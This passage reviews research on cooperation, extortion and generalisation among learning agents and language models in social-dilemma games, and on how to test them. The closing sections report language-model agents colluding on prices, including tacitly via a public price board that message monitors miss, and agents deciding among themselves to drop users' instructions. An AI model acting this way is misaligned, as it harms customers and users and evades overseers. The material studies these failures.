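Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate, but the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73 over the game, and it identified the opponent correctly only about half the time. Writing out its reasoning lowered the probability it gave to cooperating from 0.71 to 0.35. In 95% of the rounds where it misidentified the opponent, it had considered the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

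The task is difficult partly because the record can be ambiguous. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. The model can tell them apart only by cooperating and seeing how the opponent responds. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, the model loses 1 point now by running this test. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, the model can gain 2 extra points in each later round. A 70% chance of continuing after each round means 2.3 more rounds on average, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 21%.

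The mechanism needs a model to exploit unconditional cooperators and to restore cooperation with reciprocators. A model that learns only the first lacks the more important ability, because an opponent can extort only an agent that responds to rewards for cooperating.

### Adaptation in a group

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for best responses in a different game, with five commercial models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

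If a model's five partners each contribute the equal share of 20 units, the model can either contribute 20 and keep 20 for certain, or contribute nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − *p*. Contributing is the better choice only if *p* is above one half.

In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could bring no return. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at each risk level, but this hardly affected how they played.

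The researchers then put each model in a group with five scripted partners, which either always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4) or copied the group's average. Models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response happened to be the equal share. When partners' contributions were fixed, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed. The risk level, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the best response.

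The models were therefore responding to their partners, but not in the way that would earn them the most. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing once partners who gave nothing had made the target unreachable. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed another 11 or 12 units on average after that point.

The prompt may explain some of this, because it never told the models what to aim for. In a separate test with copies of one model, Huynh and colleagues added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude's contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. GPT-5.6 Luna now correctly contributed more when the risk was higher, giving 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at a 90% risk. Reinforcement learning would supply a similar goal through the reward. The games with scripted partners used only the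 original prompt, so they show what these models do by default but not whether training could make them best responders.

### Longer histories and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that showing language models more of a game's history often makes them cooperate less, even though a student that infers its opponent's strategy should benefit from seeing more. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each. The researchers tested seven open models in four games and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

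Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or above. The decline was mildest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see any history. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a shared pot, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 75% to 4%.

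The loss of cooperation seems to come from what the history contains. In a game about trust, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models tested. Normally, a single defection and the retaliation that follows it stay visible for a long time, and both can lead to further defections.

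Written reasoning often strengthened the effect. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested also cooperated less with tit-for-tat after reasoning.

These results are consistent with the models adapting, since retaliation is a response to history. Two extorters with fixed rules also cooperate less and less. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, however, trained students that had learned to extort became more cooperative as a game went on. Language models in many of these games tend to become less cooperative, and training would have to reverse that tendency.

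Liu and colleagues did reverse it in one model, Mistral-7B, by fine-tuning it on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and it also rose sharply in the three games it hadn't trained on. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended with deciding to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more. Almost perfect cooperation between copies also doesn't show whether the model would still punish a defector. If it wouldn't, a selfish student could exploit it.

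The starting model also matters. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared three training stages in seven families of models. Expanding the visible history from two to 40 rounds lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the original pretrained models, 8 points in versions trained on demonstrations, and 11 points in versions further trained on preferences or rewards.

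In the games where all players have the same choices, cooperation also fell more steeply in the later stages when it required a larger sacrifice or brought a smaller benefit. This sensitivity to payoffs could be an advantage in a mixed pool, because an opponent can use incentives to influence a student only if the student responds to them.

### What a mixed pool for language models would need

The length of the game is a practical problem. For the simple reactive opponents discussed earlier, finding the few that reward cooperation gained the student an average of 1/24 of a point per round. Over the ten rounds that Piche and colleagues used, the gain is about 0.4 points, while a single cooperative test move loses 1 point on average, so a selfish student would have no reason to test anyone. If one static opponent in ten played tit-for-tat, the gain would be about 1.4 points, enough to make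 up for one test.

Longer games fix this but take more computation. Each A2C update in Weis and colleagues' experiment used 4,096 games of 100 rounds, or about 410,000 moves. Piche and colleagues' batches in the prisoner's dilemma held 128 records of ten rounds, or 1,280 moves, and one training run took about six hours on a high-end graphics processor. A language model has already learned a lot about games and may need fewer examples, but nobody knows how many fewer.

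The end of the game also needs more care with language models than with small networks, which apparently didn't keep count over 100 rounds. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which made most of its groups miss the target. Drawing the game's length at random and telling the students only the chance of another round would leave them no known last round to reason back from.

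System prompts are an easy way to create static opponents, but the designer has to check that the prompts work. Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same approach didn't produce robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items.

In a game with messages, a student might recognise another student by its writing style. That would work like a label, and Weis and colleagues' students defected when they had labels that identified their opponents. Opponents that start from the same model and differ only in their prompts or adapters would be harder to tell apart by style than scripted programs. Removing messages would be safer for a first experiment.

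### Which links of the mechanism have evidence

The evidence for language models covers the problem well and the proposed solution only in pieces.

| Link | Small networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish training leads to defection | Shown | Shown in several open models |
| The agent adapts to its opponent within a game | Shown after training on static opponents | Partly: one model exploited unconditional cooperators but often misjudged tit-for-tat |
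| Training on varied opponents teaches this adaptation | Shown | No experiment found |
| A student learns to extort an agent that adapts within a game | Shown | Related results only: lying to a frozen model, and steering a learner's weight updates |
| A selfish student learns to cooperate with a strong reciprocator | Shown | Shown with frozen Advantage Alignment agents |
| Two extorters move towards cooperation | Shown, with some relapses under A2C | No experiment found |
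| A mixed pool produces cooperation between students | Shown in one game | No experiment found |

The gap in the third row would be the easiest to close. It needs only one language model, a set of static opponents for the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO. After training, the model would play against tit-for-tat and other rules it hadn't met. If it still treated tit-for-tat as a defector, other students would have little influence on it, and adding them to the pool would probably lead to the same defection that Piche and colleagues found.

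## Testing with unfamiliar partners and spotting failures

A high training score doesn't show that a student has learned to cooperate. The student may have learned to exploit trusting opponents, or to coordinate only with the agents it trained with. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to test the student with chosen partners and record the rewards of both the student and each partner.

### A small battery of games

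For the prisoner's dilemma, a useful first test pairs the student with five partners: an agent that always cooperates, one that always defects, tit-for-tat, a copy of the student, and a student from a separate training run. The table gives the total scores of some reference agents over 100 rounds, with the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues.

| Agent tested | With always-cooperate | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | With its own copy |
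|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always defects | 200 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | −1 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect best-responder | 200 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

The perfect best-responder has access to its partner's rule and earns the highest possible score against it. Against always-cooperate, it earns 200 points while the partner loses 100. A student that has learned its task perfectly will therefore exploit any partner that cooperates unconditionally. A designer who expects the student to meet such partners would have to change the reward or otherwise restrict the student to prevent this.

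Against tit-for-tat, the best-responder cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. A student that scores 101 has probably learned which round is last. This is a warning sign because cooperation between two such students could unravel from the last round backwards, as it does between the best-responder and a copy of itself.

A single average over the partners would hide most of this. Against the three fixed rules, always defecting averages 67.3 points and tit-for-tat averages 66.3, so always defecting ranks higher.

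A real student has to find out which partner it is facing, for instance by defecting once and watching for retaliation, as described earlier. Suppose it defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, unless the partner also defected in the first. Against the three fixed rules, this student can score 199, 0 and 100, almost the best possible. But when two copies of it play each other, both defect in the first round, each mistakes the other for a constant defector, and both end with 0. So good results against fixed rules are weak evidence of how students will treat each other.

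Even the test with a copy isn't enough, because copies share habits that strangers may lack. Two copies might cooperate only after an unusual opening that both play. They can also fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered their rewards. Cooperation with a student from another run is better evidence of a general skill, because that student had the same kind of training but different starting weights and different games.

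Weis and colleagues tested students against specific fixed rules, but those students had trained only with static opponents. They don't report how the finished cooperative students score against such rules or how students from separate runs play against each other, though both tests would take little extra work.

### Melting Pot and its test scenarios

Larger games need a wider range of test partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) provides more than 80 tests for games with 2 to 16 players. Each test scenario combines a substrate (the game's map, objects and rules) with a background population of partners that the agents being tested never meet in training. These agents may practise on the substrate as much as the designer likes, so the test measures how well they deal with new partners in a familiar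 place.

The scenarios come in three modes. In resident mode, students outnumber the held-out partners, which tests whether the students still cooperate when a few players are unfamiliar. In visitor mode, the held-out partners are the majority, and a student has to adapt to their conventions. In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one student.

Leibo and colleagues explain the need for several modes with the example of a self-driving car company. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and they have to work in both cases. A policy can pass one test and fail another. For instance, one agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do little damage, but a whole group of them destroys it.

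The main score is the average reward of the students, excluding the background population. By this measure, students trained to maximise the group's total reward often scored lower with unfamiliar partners than students trained on their own reward, even though the group reward solves the social dilemma in training.

The background agents are themselves trained with reinforcement learning. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* that designers first decide how an agent should behave, then train it with special rewards for events in the game. A short script can combine several learned behaviours. In the river-cleaning game, for instance, one background agent cleans only while other players are cleaning. One difficulty with extending mixed-pool training to such games is that agents that move at random rarely reward or punish anyone. Designers might get around this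 by training reciprocating opponents in the same way, provided they kept separate ones for testing.

### The 2023 contest

The contest that Trivedi and colleagues describe used four Melting Pot games, with 7 to 16 players each. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers tested the entries on 51 held-out ones. They scaled the scores so that 1.0 matched the best earlier method, and 8 of the 23 teams in the final evaluation scored higher.

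The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules, which its developers adjusted repeatedly after watching how their agents performed in various scenarios. The agents could tell their own teammates from background players and keep away from places where others might zap them. But in an analysis of eight teams, the entry had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma game. It won by doing very well in some games, despite doing badly in others.

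The organisers also found that teams with the highest-earning agents often left the background players with little, especially when those agents followed hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team killed the only background player and then shared its territory. They cooperated well with each other, and this raised their score in the contest.

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams game by game and using several measures of welfare would have discouraged such entries. They also suspect that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones. Testing with held-out partners can show whether a behaviour still earns reward with strangers, but a ruthless strategy can pass the test if the score counts only one side's reward.

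### Ranked policy memory

In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried to prepare agents for Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners by giving them more varied partners in training. Their method, ranked policy memory, regularly saves the current agents and groups them into ranks by the reward they earned in training. At the start of some games, it replaces every player with a saved version, picking a rank at random for each player and then a version from that rank.

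Ranking matters because most saved versions may be beginners. Suppose a memory holds 90 beginners in one rank and 10 better agents spread over nine other ranks. Picking a saved version at random would give a beginner 90% of the time, but picking a random rank first, then a version within it, reduces this to 10%.

Qiu and colleagues trained agents in six games and tested each in one held-out scenario. They report that their method raised scores by up to 402% on average over MAPPO, the standard algorithm they built on. The percentage is large partly because MAPPO did poorly in several scenarios. The tests of their method also used only three random seeds.

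The width of the ranks strongly affected scores. In the prisoner's dilemma scenario, agents scored 10.56 with the narrowest ranks and 4.24 with the widest, compared with 9.78 when the program ignored ranks. Qiu and colleagues say that finding the right width takes several attempts. A designer who judges those attempts by the score with held-out partners is in effect training on those partners, and needs new ones for the final test.

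Ranked policy memory also shares a weakness with the buffer of past agent versions that Piche and colleagues used for language models. The saved versions differ in skill, but they may not include any reciprocators.

### Language models in the Concordia contest

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the resident and visitor tests to language models. Their 2024 contest used five situations described in text, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Every team used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Teams submitted only the code around the model, such as memory and instructions, so the contest compared ways of directing a model rather than ways of training one.

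The final evaluation used new scenarios and new background players. The best entries also played each other. This is a stronger test than playing agents written by the organisers, because each entry came from a different designer.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five of the 25 teams' agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the skill an agent needs to penalise defection.

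Several participants found that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain some of the low scores. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text or lost track of its goal. Results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the drop between practice and final scenarios is a reason to keep some partners hidden until the final evaluation.

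### What happens when partners keep changing

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Past play that a model could see | Average score |
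|---|---|---|
| A single round | None | 0.072 |
| Same partner in every round | Their last three rounds together | 0.587 |
| New partner in every round | The partner's last three rounds with others | 0.321 |
| New partner in every round | The same, plus the record of those earlier partners | 0.227 |

Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so on average four more rounds followed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point immediately, but loses 1 point in each later round if the partner then defects forever. With a fixed partner who responds this way, the player gives up an expected 4 points to gain 1. The same calculation applies when partners change, but only if strangers punish a bad record and reward a good one.

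The models didn't do this reliably. When partners changed, they cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against players that had just defected. This can make defection spread, because a player that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it for that. The models cooperated even less when they were shown the records of earlier partners, although this information should help players recognise justified punishment.

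Tewolde, the lead author, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the work, that the extra records may have become clutter and that the models had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting them. The results varied considerably across the four games, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The average was 0.695 when models could delegate their moves to a mediator and 0.801 when they could sign contracts with payments. These models can therefore cooperate with strangers, but a public record alone wasn't enough to secure cooperation.

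This matters for students from a mixed pool because they have trained in only one of these arrangements. They meet a new opponent in each game but play it for 100 rounds, so they learn to respond to how that opponent treats them. If partners changed every round, the students would have to judge a partner by how it treats others, which they haven't been trained to do and which would need a separate test.

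The choice of test partners can also change which agent looks best. In one of the CoopEval games with contracts, the open model Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, and Qwen3-30B finished second-worst. A test report should therefore give the score with each partner, so readers can weight the partners by how often they expect to meet them.

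### Defection on some seeds

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end in cooperation or in defection, as Weis and colleagues' pairs of A2C extorters did. If eight runs reach 1 point a round and two reach 0, the average is 0.8, which could also come from ten students that each mostly cooperate. The designer has to plot each run separately to see the split.

A few successful runs don't rule this failure out. If one run in five ends in defection, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and ten will about 11% of the time. All ten seeds succeeded in the main experiment of Weis and colleagues, but at the 95% confidence level that is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Thirty successful runs would lower that limit to about 10%.

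The timing of the test also matters, because even the A2C pairs that later got worse could have passed an early one. Saving students at regular intervals and running all the tests on each saved version would catch a later collapse.

### Exploitation of adaptive partners

A student that extorts its partners can look cooperative because its partners cooperate. The sign of extortion is an unequal split with a partner that adapts, such as the three-to-one split in the earlier example.

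The student's own score isn't enough to detect extortion, since an extorter can score lower than it would under mutual cooperation, as the PPI extorter did. Games against a copy of the student don't reveal extortion either, since both sides have the same policy and score the same on average. The battery therefore needs a sixth partner, a frozen student that has learned to adapt to static opponents but not to extort.

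The designer should also check whether other agents can exploit the student. A fixed battery can miss this weakness because none of its partners is trained to exploit that particular student. One way to test for it is to freeze the finished student and train a new agent against it alone. If the new agent learns to earn well over 1 point a round, the student gives in too easily. Weis and colleagues did this with their frozen adapters, but they don't report doing it with the students that had learned to cooperate in the mixed pool.

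### Overfitting to the pool

A student has overfitted to its pool if it does well with the agents it trained with but badly with similar agents from elsewhere. In an example from economics, *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of simulated sellers with Q-learning. In each period, both sellers chose a price after seeing both prices from the previous period. Here, keeping the price high corresponds to cooperation and undercutting the other seller to defection.

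Eschenbaum and colleagues measured profits with an index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the highest level the two sellers could achieve together. After training, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other punished it, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

The researchers then paired sellers from separate runs. The market was the same and both sellers had learned to keep prices high, but on average their prices fell to competitive levels. Letting them play for longer with fixed policies made no difference. When the new rival also had different costs, the index was on average 72% lower than in training.

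The cause was how the sellers responded to unusual prices. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish a price cut in different ways. Each seller had learned responses that worked with its own partner, so a stranger's reactions led the two away from that price. Sellers that kept learning together recovered much of the lost profit, but slowly. The original training had taken more than two million periods on average.

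Overfitting therefore shows up as a gap between a student's score with its training partners and its score with a student from another run. These sellers each trained with only one partner, the smallest possible pool. A varied pool should narrow the gap, since no single set of responses works with everyone in it. But a student can still overfit to a varied pool if all its members share some trait that strangers lack.

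### Cooperation that harms outsiders

The sellers' failure to cooperate benefited their customers. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 for a product and can charge 14 or 16. One hundred customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge 16, each earns 300, and if both charge 14, each earns 200. If only one charges 14, it earns 400 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 16 is the cooperative move. When both sellers charge 16 instead of 14, they earn 200 more in total, all of it paid by their customers.

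Economists call this algorithmic collusion when pricing programs learn it without an agreement between their owners. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to about 2015 and credits a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues with making it widely debated. High prices alone don't prove collusion in the strict sense, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reserves for cases in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. The forced price cut helps identify such cases, because punishment shows that each seller's high price depends on the other's.

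It is uncertain how far the simulations apply to real markets. Most use Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reviews a finding that prices rise in two-firm markets when both firms use pricing algorithms, as well as work suggesting that such algorithms can lower revenue when competitors set prices by fixed rules.

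Better training could make this problem worse. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that when sellers had less information to base their prices on, high prices did carry over to unfamiliar rivals in some markets, because the sellers had learned simpler patterns. Training against a varied pool also aims to produce behaviour that works with strangers. Nobody appears to have tested it on sellers, but if it worked, high prices would carry over to unfamiliar rivals and customers would lose the protection they had in the original experiment.

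Language models can reach the same outcome without any such training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game with three to eight agents, each of which paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed them. A monitor that only reads messages would have missed this second case.

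The outsiders can also be the agents' own users. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same piece of software. In several runs with its Mythos 5 model, the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest, and the losers gave up their assigned task. This ended a damaging conflict, but the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to drop.

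Some agents collude within a team that is supposed to share a goal. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines language-model agents that form a coalition inside a cooperative system. Its tests include assigning software tasks and transferring hospital patients, and it reports collusive behaviour across several leading models.

This failure harms someone whose reward the usual score leaves out. The two-player battery can't detect it, because the prisoner's dilemma has no third party. In a test with customers, users or bystanders, the designer can run the same scenario with and without the students and compare what the others receive. Leibo and colleagues proposed this kind of check for Melting Pot's background players, along with a measure of how evenly any gain or harm is spread among them. For the simulated sellers, the designer can check the price customers pay, which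 is highest when the pair scores perfectly on cooperation.
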